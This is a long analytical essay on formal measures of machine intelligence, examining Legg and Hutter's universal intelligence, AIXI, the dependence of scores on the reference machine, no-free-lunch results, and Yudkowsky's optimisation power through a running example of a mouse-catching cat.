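A complex environment isn't always difficult. Suppose a barn is full of elaborate machinery, and mice drop into the cat's mouth whatever the cat does. Describing the barn takes a long program, but every policy is perfect there. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because an agent applying Occam's razor is guessing how its world works, and the simplest world consistent with what it has seen may or may not be easy to succeed in. Legg later allowed that weighting environments by the complexity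 of their simplest good solution "may have some merit".

### A cat and a generalist

An example with three environments and invented scores shows how the formula handles mice.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Cat | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Longer pattern | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Catching mice | 20 bits | 0.00000095 | 1 | 0.2 |
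| **Total** | | | **0.00000095** | **0.016** |

The cat catches mice perfectly but scores only 1 × 2⁻²⁰. The generalist scores 0.5 × 2⁻⁵ + 0.5 × 2⁻¹⁰ + 0.2 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.016, which is nearly 17,000 times as much. A lead of about 0.000025 in the simple pattern would be enough to offset its entire loss on mice.

Twenty bits is too low an estimate, and it inflates the cat's score. A program that described a mouse, a barn and how bodies move would be far longer, so the true weight of catching mice would be much smaller. The two zeros, however, are too low. People can train cats with food, so a real cat would get some reward from simple patterns, and almost its whole score would come from them.

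The formula therefore corrects the original absurd ranking, but it can produce a new one. A third agent that scores 0.6 on the simple pattern and zero on everything else would total 0.019, which beats the generalist. The example exaggerates this risk because it has only one environment at each level of complexity, whereas there are many more long programs than short ones. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, checked how the weight is spread when programs are drawn at random in a very simple language. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. By 30 symbols, many of the environments looked incomprehensible to them. An agent that could handle only the simplest patterns would therefore miss a large part of the total.

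### How the sample agents rank

Legg and Hutter give no numerical scores for real systems. They describe several agents and argue about their order:

- The *random* agent picks every action by chance.
- The *basic* agent keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. It takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.
- The *2back* agent keeps a similar table for the last two cycles.
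- The *2forward* agent also looks ahead, choosing the action with the best expected reward over the next two cycles.

They rank these in the order listed, from lowest to highest. They separate the basic agent from 2back with an environment that gives a reward only when an action differs from the previous one. The best policy is to alternate, but the basic agent doesn't store its last action. They separate 2back from 2forward with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward immediately, while climbing gives none until the slide down, which gives a much larger one. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding yields more than five times the reward of resting twice, but an agent that chooses actions only by their next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb.

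The argument for this order is plausible but not a proof. A larger table can represent more patterns but takes longer to fill, so the basic agent could beat 2back in an environment that gives most of its reward early.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, ranks below the basic agent. Chess is one environment with a small weight, and the program can't exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. Legg and Hutter think this ranking is right, since Garry Kasparov could still play well if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would need its programmers to adapt it.

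Legg's thesis adds that an agent able to learn only to predict endless zeros or endless ones also outranks Deep Blue, because those sequences have very short programs. Legg writes that intuition suggests the reverse, but replies that such cases arise only with artificial specialists, since any human who can play chess can also predict a row of zeros. That is true of humans, but the measure was supposed to cover arbitrary machines. He also concludes that AI research had gone backwards by this standard when it turned to specialised systems.

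Human scores are the hardest to predict. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments, but note that much of the brain is specialised for human senses and wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well. In a related experiment that Legg and Veness mention, people did no better than a simple learning program in small artificial environments with three, six or nine states. Legg and Veness suspect that those environments had a random structure that suits algorithms, so the result doesn't show how people would score on the full measure. In step 3 of the mice argument, the ranking of people above cats is presented as obvious, but nobody has derived even that ranking from the formula.

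### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

For any fixed reference machine, Legg and Hutter can say which agent comes first. It is AIXI, Hutter's combination of planning with Solomonoff's method of prediction. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version with a fixed lifetime, which chooses each action as follows:

1. Keep every program that would have produced all the observations and rewards so far, given the actions taken.
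2. Weight each surviving program by 2^(−length).
3. For each possible action, work out the expected reward over the rest of the agent's life. Average over what the environment might do, and assume that the agent makes the best choice at each later step.
4. Take the action with the highest expected total, observe what happens, and start again.

Suppose only two programs remain, a 12-bit program in which a mouse comes out of the left hole and a 14-bit program in which a mouse comes out of the right. Their weights give the left hole a probability of 80%. If catching the left mouse earns a reward of 0.2, catching the right one earns 0.9, and nothing else affects the reward, then waiting on the left has an expected reward of 0.16 and waiting on the right 0.18. AIXI therefore waits on the right, even though it gives the left hole a higher probability.

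AIXI ranks first because an agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in an environment drawn at random according to the weights, which is the quantity AIXI maximises. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence.

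Hutter also proved that no other agent dominates AIXI. This does little to distinguish AIXI, because no agent dominates the world's best mouse-catching cat either. A stronger result is that AIXI eventually performs as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can learn to do so.

### The objection that nobody can compute it

Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, nobody can calculate an agent's score exactly. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not also be a test, and they compare intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check for every regularity. In practice, people run a series of statistical tests. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

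This is a good reply, but the comparison shows only that an uncomputable definition can be respectable, not that this one describes intelligence. A definition based on any fixed list of tasks is open to abuse, because a programmer could build a machine that only answers IQ questions.

Legg and Veness later built a working test. They generated random programs in a language with a handful of symbols and used each program as an environment. Longer programs turn up less often, so shorter ones get more weight without any need to calculate complexities. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, and ran each remaining program once normally and once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They averaged the rewards over 10,000 samples for most agents.

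With 100,000 cycles per trial, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, a program that tracked only the average reward of each action, three increasingly refined learning algorithms, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn. Small changes to the language made little difference.

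The experiment shows that people can estimate something close to the measure. It is weaker evidence that the measure is correct, as Legg and Veness admit. All the agents except the random one were programs designed to learn from rewards, and the expected order came from researchers who already judged such programs by how much reward they collect.

Critics in online forums have made a sharper version of the complaint about AIXI. They argue that intelligence is supposed to be useful, so if nobody can run a maximally intelligent agent, the definition of intelligence must be mistaken. They asked for a single working system based on AIXI.

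Defenders reply that AIXI was always an abstract model, and Hutter calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". It is only *limit-computable*: a program can keep improving its guess at AIXI's next action until it settles on the right one, but there is no general way to tell when it has. This answers the charge of contradiction. Engineers can rate real engines by how close they come to a frictionless one, even though a frictionless engine is impossible to build. The practical benefit comes from having an intelligent agent rather than a definition of one.

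By 2012 there was a modest answer to the critics' demand for a working system. Hutter had defined a version of AIXI with limits on time and memory, but it was still far too slow to run. He points instead to a version of MC-AIXI that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker, and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. These are small games, and in 2008 Legg wrote that mainstream researchers had not adopted any practical algorithm derived from the theory.

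### The objection from running time

An agent gets the same score whether it takes a second or a million years to choose an action. Several other definitions include resource limits, such as Ray Kurzweil's, which requires the optimal use of "limited resources – including time". Legg and Hutter consider such conditions "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if resource limits are unavoidable, every real agent faces them anyway. If someone instead discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

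The rat example is a convincing argument against dividing ability by brain size, but it doesn't show that speed is irrelevant. In the formal framework, the environment waits for the agent to act, so an agent would get full marks for a perfect pounce even if it worked it out an hour after a real mouse would have left.

A defender could treat each cycle as a fixed slice of time, say a tenth of a second, and count a failure to respond as an action. A slow thinker would then miss most of its chances to act, and its score would fall without any change to the formula. This preserves the claim that resource limits are unnecessary, at least for physical agents, but someone has to choose the length of the slice. With slices of a tenth of a second, a cat might outscore a careful planner that would easily beat it if each slice lasted a day.

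For practical tests, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts the running time of the environment's program. This measure doesn't count the agent's running time, but the formula does reward learning in fewer cycles, since an agent that does so will usually collect more reward.

### The objection that only behaviour counts

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in an enormous table, yet seems to have no intelligence of its own. Such a machine would also score highly on universal intelligence if its table were large enough. With ten possible perceptions per cycle, a table covering 20 cycles would need about 10²⁰ entries. Nobody could build a useful one, but the objection only requires that it be possible in principle.

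Legg and Hutter accept the result, saying that if the table succeeds in a huge range of environments, they do not care how it does so. They answer John Searle's Chinese room in the same way. Searle imagined a person who gives good answers in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding the language. Legg and Hutter reply that understanding has no practical importance unless it affects performance in some environment, in which case the measure already includes its effect. They say the same of consciousness and emotion.

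For an engineer who wants a capable machine, this is a reasonable position. It is less satisfying as an account of what people mean by intelligence. Many would say that the table only stores the results of someone else's intelligence, and they would find ranking it above a person as absurd as ranking a cat above one. Legg and Hutter can accept that ranking and keep their definition, but someone who defines intelligence as catching mice could likewise accept that cats outrank people. Legg and Hutter also need to claim that success in general is what matters, whatever produces it, and that claim lets strength and wealth count toward intelligence wherever they increase reward.

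## Whether environments can be weighted without bias

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses Legg and Hutter's score as its standard of general intelligence, and describes it as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks. An average needs weights, and a critic can apply the parity argument to the weights as easily as to the tasks. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight, but someone who wanted to avoid bias would probably start by weighting every environment equally.

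### Equal weights make all agents equal

In the smallest interesting case, an environment is a function that takes 0 or 1 as input and returns 0 or 1, and there are only four such functions.

| Function | Output for 0 | Output for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy | 0 | 1 |
| Reverse | 1 | 0 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent sees the output for 0 and has to guess the output for 1. If it guesses the same output, it is right for "always 0" and "always 1" and wrong for the other two functions. If it guesses the opposite, it is right for "copy" and "reverse". Every other rule is also right half the time, because whichever output the agent sees, two functions fit it and they give different outputs for 1.

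*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the same thing for any finite number of inputs and outputs. In its example, a function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18, and it is known to return 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three observations. For the input 0, each of the 19 possible outputs is returned by the same number of them, about 15 quintillion. Most people would guess that the function returns 0 for 0, but the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 also fits the observations, and it returns 9.

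Results of this kind are called *no-free-lunch theorems*. The best known is by David Wolpert and William Macready, who proved in 1997 that all optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, provided that an algorithm never tries the same action twice. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a version for agents that earn rewards. He considered environments with a finite number of internal states, gave equal weight to all those with the same number of states, and required that an environment never return to a state it has left. Every agent, even one that acts by tossing a coin, then has the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards, or 0.5 if the only rewards are 0 and 1.

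The proof matches each environment with others that differ from it only in the reward for one action in one state. The agent can reach that state at most once, so it behaves identically in all of these environments until then. The higher rewards in some offset the lower rewards in others. Hibbard thinks that states never repeat in the physical universe either, because some irreversible process is always under way somewhere.

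Equal weights therefore remove the absurd ranking only by removing every ranking. They also aren't quite neutral. Hibbard points out that several of his environments can differ internally but behave identically, so a behaviour gets more weight when more environments produce it.

The usual reply is that nobody lives in a random environment. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges accepts the theorems but argues that they would matter only if people drew their problems at random from all possible ones, whereas real problems resemble each other. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that intelligence is suited only to the problems found in worlds with regularities. This is a good reason to reject equal weights, but it does not by itself justify any particular unequal weights, because repeating the last outcome and reversing it are both regularities.

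Experience alone can't choose between them, as an example from Ebtekar and colleagues shows. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one of the possible functions on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day all the creatures receive the same input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if all the functions were equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 gets through a fourth day with a new input, which is no better than chance. Selection helps on new inputs only if some functions were more common than others in the first generation. The same holds for learning which kinds of problem to expect, because a series of past problems fits every possible next problem equally well. A measure that ranks agents therefore needs unequal weights from the start.

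### A reference machine that puts the cat first

Legg and Hutter's weights come from program lengths, which depend on the reference machine. In the three-environment example, the generalist beat the cat by nearly 17,000 to 1. Now suppose someone replaces the reference machine with one that works like this:

- If a program starts with 0, the machine runs the mouse-catching environment.
- If a program starts with 1, the machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the old machine would.

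Catching mice now has a 1-bit program, and every other program is one bit longer than before.

| Environment | Old length | New length | New weight | Cat | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 5 bits | 6 bits | 0.0156 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Longer pattern | 10 bits | 11 bits | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Catching mice | 20 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.5** | **0.108** |

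The cat now scores more than four times as high as the generalist. Nearly all of the generalist's score comes from its poor mouse-catching, which contributes 0.1.

The new machine is still universal, because it can run any of the old machine's programs after a leading 1. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller does the same with a string of a million coin tosses. Given random input, an ordinary machine would produce that string with probability about 2^(−1,000,000), but a machine with the string built in produces it more than half the time. Müller calls such a machine unnatural, but adds that in this branch of mathematics "all the universal computers are created equal".

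Hibbard had already shown that one favourite environment can be made to outweigh all the others combined. He reserves the program "1" for the favourite, makes useless every program that starts with between one and *n* zeros followed by a 1, and puts *n* + 1 zeros in front of all the old programs. With *n* = 10, all other environments together weigh less than 0.001. If the favourite is catching mice, the cat scores between 0.5 and 0.501 and the generalist between 0.1 and 0.101, so each agent's universal intelligence is almost exactly half its skill at catching mice. Universal intelligence can therefore reproduce the definition it was supposed to replace, as closely as anyone likes, without any change to the formula.

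### Why the invariance theorem doesn't prevent this

People who work with Kolmogorov complexity often set the choice of machine aside by citing the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant *c* such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every object x.

The constant is the length of a translator, a program that makes U behave like V. The new machine in the example needs one extra bit to imitate the old one, so no complexity rises by more than 1. To imitate the new machine, the old one needs a translator that contains a description of catching mice. That environment's complexity fell from 20 bits to 1, so the constant in this direction must be at least 19. The ranking reverses even though the theorem holds in both directions.

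A constant of 19 bits hardly matters when measuring a file of a million bits. But Legg and Hutter use complexity as an exponent, so subtracting 19 bits multiplies the weight by 2¹⁹, or 524,288, which is how the weight of catching mice rose from 0.00000095 to 0.5. For ordinary programming languages, the constant is the length of an interpreter. Even a very short interpreter of 1,000 bits would allow weights to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰¹.

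*Realism about the external world* (2026) says that researchers in the field deal with this by treating the choice of machine as largely insignificant and proving only what is true for every machine. That rule is sensible, but it rules out the claim that the generalist outranks the cat, which is not true for every machine.

A bad choice of machine does much less harm to prediction than to an intelligence score. When Solomonoff's method predicts a sequence of bits that a program can generate, the sequence's complexity limits the number of mistakes. A worse machine raises this limit by a fixed amount, and with enough data the predictions depend little on the machine. More data doesn't correct an intelligence score in this way, because the score's weights stay the same however much the agent learns.

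### What Leike and Hutter proved

The most thorough treatment is by Jan Leike and one of the measure's own inventors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, allow any weighting that gives every computable environment some weight, has a total of at most 1, and can be approximated from below by a program. Within those limits they prove the following, where the margin can be as small as anyone likes:

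- Take any weighting as the measure. Some version of AIXI, built with a different weighting, scores within the margin of the lowest possible score.
- Take any version of AIXI. Under some weighting it scores almost 0, while the best agents score almost 1.
- Take any agent whose behaviour a program can compute. Under some weighting it scores within the margin of the highest possible score.

The third result covers an agent that does nothing, and also a cat that only stalks, if a program can compute the cat's behaviour. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) summarises the finding as follows: the choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. This is exactly true for agents with a finite lifetime, while other software agents can be made optimal to within an arbitrarily small margin.

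The main argument in "Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" uses a *dogmatic* weighting. This weighting favors a chosen policy, such as "always wait by the left hole", by putting most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. AIXI with this weighting follows the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. While it follows the policy, its observations are the same as they would be in a normal environment, so it never learns that deviating wouldn't end its rewards. AIXI has no counterpart to the invariance theorem because an agent, unlike a predictor, may never take the action that would reveal its mistake.

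Leike and Hutter's second construction is a universal machine for an agent with a lifetime of *m* steps. It scrambles the agent's actions in every possible way, with equal weight on each. On average, the agent's choices then have no effect on its rewards, so every policy is optimal, which restores the no-free-lunch result. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, since all its programs are longer than *m* bits and a longer lifetime needs a different machine.

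A ranking holds under every weighting only if one agent dominates the other, and they also prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. Suppose two agents act identically up to some point and then differ while there is still reward to earn. One environment can lead them to that point and then give all the remaining reward to whichever agent acts as the first one does. Another environment can do the same for the second agent. Hibbard's construction can put half the total weight on either of these environments, so for any two such agents, the choice of reference machine can rank either one higher.

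Once someone has chosen a machine, every agent has a definite score, and AIXI's is still the highest. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, but their result does not prove that all weightings are equally good. They suggest using their bad machines as examples of what a natural machine should not be like.

### A finite list decides almost everything

Hibbard's paper also shows that for any machine, even a perfectly reasonable one, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score. The weights add up to no more than 1, so after enough environments, the remaining weights total less than any given amount, say 0.01. The infinitely many environments left can't change any agent's score by more than that.

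To within 0.01, then, universal intelligence measures performance on a fixed list of tasks with fixed weights, just as a task-based definition does. A defender can fairly reply that the list may be astronomically long and that nobody picked the items one by one, which makes it harder to bias by accident. But the list depends on which machine was chosen, and a different machine would have produced a different list. Including every environment therefore moves the arbitrary choice into the weights, where it is harder to see.

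Hibbard also doubts that simple environments should count for more. Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short programs as answers, but the programs in this measure are questions, and longer ones tend to be harder, so perhaps they should count for more. That isn't possible with infinitely many environments, because the total weight has to be finite. Hibbard therefore proposes a finite model with a smallest and a largest environment size, in which harder environments can have greater weight. Someone still has to choose the two sizes and the weights of the environments between them.

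*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces Legg and Hutter's sum with a more practical, finite list of tasks, each scored from 0 to 1 and weighted by difficulty. The cat ranked first in this kind of table when catching mice had enough weight.

### Looking for a natural machine

The obvious objection to the mouse machine is that someone designed it to favor the cat. In the three-environment example, the old weights of the two patterns would keep people ahead of the cat unless catching mice had a program of five bits or fewer. To give it one that short, a machine would have to treat a mouse, a barn and the movements of bodies as no more complex than the simplest pattern on the list. This and the small effect of changing Legg and Veness's test language make it plausible that all ordinary machines rank people above cats, but nobody has proved it, and closer comparisons could still depend on the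 machine.

A rule against complicated machines would exclude one with a million coin tosses built in, but it would be less effective against simple prejudices. Leike and Hutter calculate that the translator for a dogmatic machine needs roughly as many bits as it takes to describe an ordinary machine, the favoured policy and the margin. A policy such as "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe. If the margin is 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter also consider requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine, but object that someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

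*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests looking at encodings instead of universal machines. Two universal machines that use the same encoding give the same complexities, so choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding. It is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is.

Müller tried to define naturalness without relying on anyone's intuition. An unnatural machine is hard for other machines to imitate. The old machine must read at least 19 bits before it imitates the mouse machine, whereas the mouse machine imitates the old one as soon as it reads a 1. Müller therefore imagined a random walk among all universal machines, in which each machine is fed random bits until it imitates another universal machine, and the walk then moves to that machine and repeats the process. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent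 at each machine would measure how natural that machine was, and an average over all machines would remove the need to choose one.

The walk doesn't settle, because Müller shows that there is an endless chain of machines in which each imitates a slightly altered copy of itself, with a probability that approaches 1 along the chain. A walk that enters the chain has at least a 28% chance of never leaving it. Walks among smaller sets of machines can settle, but somebody has to choose the set, and Müller proves that there is no unique choice. If a set works, applying a computable rule that swaps the names of the outputs to every machine in it produces another set that works equally well.

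This also undermines the appeal to encodings. In Müller's example, one person describes a box of gas by listing the particles' positions first, and another lists their velocities first. Neither order is more correct, and the two can give the same gas different complexities. Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the choice of machine will run into the same problem. The theorem covers only one such attempt, so it doesn't prove the wider conclusion, but the argument for it is strong. Allowing only *simple* renamings would not solve the problem, because deciding which renamings are simple also requires choosing a machine.

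Averaging over machines with some other set of weights doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) assigns weights to the machines and finds that, when every universal machine is included, the resulting predictors form the same class as those from single machines. Averaging therefore produces another predictor from the class we were trying to choose from.

### Starting from what someone already knows

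Eleven years after the negative results, Hutter returned to the problem with Ebtekar and a third researcher. They give up on absolute simplicity, noting that any weighting can look like a preference for simplicity if the language is chosen to suit it. They replace it with *accessibility*. Something is more accessible the shorter the instruction needed to reach it from an *information vantage point*, which is everything the observer already has. To point to *Hamlet*, someone with no books needs the full text, someone with an internet connection needs a web address, and someone who has memorised the play needs the title.

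Formally, they give the reference machine a second tape containing all this information. If the observer has a better machine, its interpreter is already on the tape and programs need only a short reference to use it, so the original machine matters much less. They prove that another predictor can outperform this one by more than a fixed constant only to the extent that its program contains information about the data that is missing from the vantage point.

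This is a real improvement as an account of good prediction, because nobody can be blamed for failing to use information they could not reach. It is less help with ranking a cat and a person, because the theorem is about predictors, not agents that act. Anyone using it to weight environments would also have to say whose vantage point counts, since mice are very accessible to a barn cat.

In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a related repair, which weights environments by how likely the agent is to meet them. The practical case for this, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), is that agents that already know a lot about Earth do better here, so nobody should want to ride in a self-driving car run by AIXI. Passengers have no reason to care that Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

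Hibbard's final proposal is to write environments in an ordinary programming language, with limits on program length and with numbers for actions and observations. Short programs like these usually respond to similar actions in similar ways, as much of the physical world does, so agents can generalize from one action to similar ones. He accepts that this biases the measure towards environments like our world, and thinks a useful measure needs that bias.

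The drawback is clear when two agents encounter different environments. Suppose catching mice makes up 60% of what a barn cat encounters and 1% of what the generalist encounters, and the two patterns make up the rest.

| Weights taken from | Cat's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|
| The cat's life | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| The generalist's life | 0.01 | 0.497 |

The cat scores higher, 0.6 to 0.497, when each agent is judged by its own life, which brings back the absurd ranking. Judging both by the same life requires someone to choose whose life to use.

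Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, accepts this dependence and argues that a claim of general intelligence has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how likely each one is, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Majumdar says the same of people, whose abilities suit a narrow range of natural and cultural tasks. The paper also warns that roughly correct weights may not be enough, because an arbitrarily small shift in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as general if it adds tasks on which the system fails badly.

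### Sampling the tasks

Test designers can avoid choosing individual tasks by letting a program generate them. In 2010, José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an intelligence test of this kind that would give an estimate whenever the examiner stopped it. Legg and Veness ran their sampled version a year later. The best argument for sampling is that test-takers can't prepare for particular tasks and designers can't add their favourites. But the generator's language determines which tasks come up often, so sampling estimates a weighting without making it less arbitrary.

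*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) argues that the earlier formal definitions never supplied a concrete, computable family of tasks with an explicit scale of difficulty. The paper builds such a family from combinations of rules, and makes a test harder by leaving more rules, or different ones, out of training. Researchers can then measure how well a system generalises within the family, but they chose the family themselves.

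Hernández-Orallo's work on generated tests goes back to the C-test of 1998, which used letter series. It dealt with the problem of the four functions by including only questions for which all the rules of near-minimal length give the same next letter. This excludes the series *a, b, b, c, c*, because "the *n*th letter *n* times" continues it with *c*, while "one *a*, then each letter twice" continues it with *d*, and the two rules are about equally long. The method works well on a given machine, but another machine might make one of the rival rules much shorter.

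Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, replaces the miniature computer of the old test with a language model. The programs are now prompts in ordinary language. The difficulty of a question is the lowest value, over all prompts that lead the model to the right continuation, of

−log₂ P(prompt | question) + log₂(number of tokens the model processes).

The first term is small if the model assigns the prompt a high probability given the question, and the second adds a penalty for long reasoning. "The kings and queens of England" is a high-probability prompt for a modern model, so a series of English monarchs is an easy question, although a computer without such a model would need the entire list.

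Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models, using a reference model with 14 billion parameters. Difficulty in bits had a rank correlation of −0.79 with performance on the questions, and the models' ability scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many other benchmarks. These figures are impressive for such a small reference model, but the twelve models, like the reference model, learned from human writing, so we should expect some agreement about what is easy. Nobody has tried the test on a system that learned from something else.

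Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the method fixes the reference machine to human culture. This is more honest than presenting a machine as neutral, and it is useful because people want AI systems to work in a human world. But it favors humans over cats from the start, because whatever people write about gets a shorter description and therefore more weight.

### Removing the machine altogether

Michael Timothy Bennett attributes the bias to treating a mind as software that reaches the world only through an interpreter. The measure can then use a different interpreter from the agent's, so the agent in effect acts in one reality and is scored in another. Bennett's *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) instead treats the agent as part of the world, with no interpreter in between.

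He also replaces description length with *weakness*. A set of rules is weaker if an agent can use it to complete more tasks. Suppose a cat has seen mice come out of the left hole every night. Both "mice use the left hole in this barn" and "mice use the hole nearest the grain" fit everything it has seen. The second also applies in other barns, so it is weaker, and Bennett would prefer it even if its description were longer. A list of past chess games is at the opposite extreme, because each entry applies to only one game, while the rules of chess apply to every game.

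Within this framework, Bennett proves that choosing the weakest rules that fit is necessary and sufficient for maximising intelligence, and that choosing the shortest is not necessary. He also reports experiments in which choosing rules by weakness worked substantially better than choosing them by description length. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, weakness is computable if the world is described with a finite set of basic programs.

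This is a serious answer to Leike and Hutter, because it removes the component they manipulated. It seems less successful against the parity argument. Weakness counts each task as one unit. Listing catching mice by day and by night as separate tasks already helped the cat under equal weights, and a different set of basic programs could divide up the tasks differently here too. Bennett himself notes another drawback, which is that the calculation is computationally complex. To make it tractable, he suggests adding assumptions suited to a particular domain, such as all the tasks a human would undertake.

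## Optimisation power, and how it differs from strength and wealth

Most of the measures discussed so far score a system on tasks or environments that someone else chose. Yudkowsky's method instead scores a system's effect on its surroundings by the system's own preferences. A cat's score depends on what the cat wants, so nobody has to decide whether catching mice matters more than playing chess.

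### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, describes a calculation that goes like this:

1. List everything that could have happened, and give each outcome a share of the total. The simplest choice is equal shares.
2. Rank the outcomes by the system's preferences.
3. Add up the shares of the outcome that did happen and of every other outcome that the system likes at least as much.
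4. Take −log₂ of that sum.

A system's *optimisation power*, measured in bits, depends on what fraction of possible outcomes are at least as good as the one it reached. Each halving of that fraction adds one bit. A system scores 10 bits if the fraction is one in 1,024, and about 20 bits if it is one in a million. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good.

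Yudkowsky illustrates optimisation power with a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the other possible arrangements of those atoms would be a vehicle. Designing the car therefore took a great deal of optimisation power, even though faster and safer cars are possible.

A single result can score highly by luck. If a lottery sells a million tickets and one wins, the winner scores 20 bits. Yudkowsky avoids this by calling something an optimisation process only if it reaches the same goal on different occasions and from different starting points. A commenter on his *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) suggested averaging the score over many runs. This also solves the problem that adding up bits raises the score when a system merely repeats a task. A robot that always solves a puzzle with eight positions scores 3 bits for one puzzle and 6 bits for two, although it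 hasn't become better at solving them.

### Efficient and cross-domain

Yudkowsky doesn't equate optimisation power with intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

Yudkowsky uses "efficient" to mean that optimisation power is divided by the resources used. A senior AI researcher had suggested measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this treated using resources as an achievement, and compared it to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write. Muehlhauser (2012) adopted Yudkowsky's definition and illustrated it with two agents that are equally good at getting what they want. The one that needs far less time and computation seems more intelligent. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards because it needed a global ecosystem and billions of years to produce the butterfly,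 even though no engineer can build one.

The "cross-domain" requirement addresses the objection about the cat. Elsewhere Yudkowsky describes a tiger that will follow a person who runs, dodges or hides, and will wait under the tree if the person climbs one. Poisoned meat defeats the tiger because nothing in its nature prepares it for that. Similarly, a barn cat may exert 10 bits of optimisation power every night over where the mice end up, but almost none over anything else. A person can steer many things, including mice, which they can control by setting traps or getting a cat.

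This handles the absurd ranking well, but it requires a way to count domains. The LessWrong commenter Infotropism2 pointed out that people can define domains however they like. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, uses his definition and admits that it is still vague. In a footnote, MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) suggests fixing a standard distribution of preferences and environments, weighted by what people care about. Doing science would then count for more than painting abstract art, and success in the solar system would count for more than success inside a black hole. This weighting is openly chosen, so it faces the same parity argument as any other weighting of environments.

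### What counts as a random result

An outcome's score also depends on the shares in the first step of the calculation. Suppose a cat catches a mouse and wants nothing else.

| How someone lists the outcomes | Share at least as good as a catch | Cat's score |
|---|---|---|
| "Caught" and "not caught", with equal weight | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 1,024 equally weighted courses of events, one ending in a catch | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
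| 1,024 equally weighted courses of events, 256 ending in a catch | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The cat and its pounce are the same in every row. If two systems have the same preferences over the same outcomes, the choice of list can't reverse their order, because the one with the better result never has the larger share. But a cat and a baker want different things, so their order can change. If the baker scores 5 bits for a good loaf, the baker ranks above the cat on the first list and below it on the second. The choice of list therefore matters most for the comparisons that the mice objection is about.

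"How to measure optimisation power" raises the same problem by asking what "a million random tries" means. One answer is to use the probability that each outcome would have had without optimisation. "Towards Measures of Optimisation" makes this explicit with a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Using probabilities has an advantage over counting outcomes, because dividing an outcome into finer ones doesn't change its total probability.

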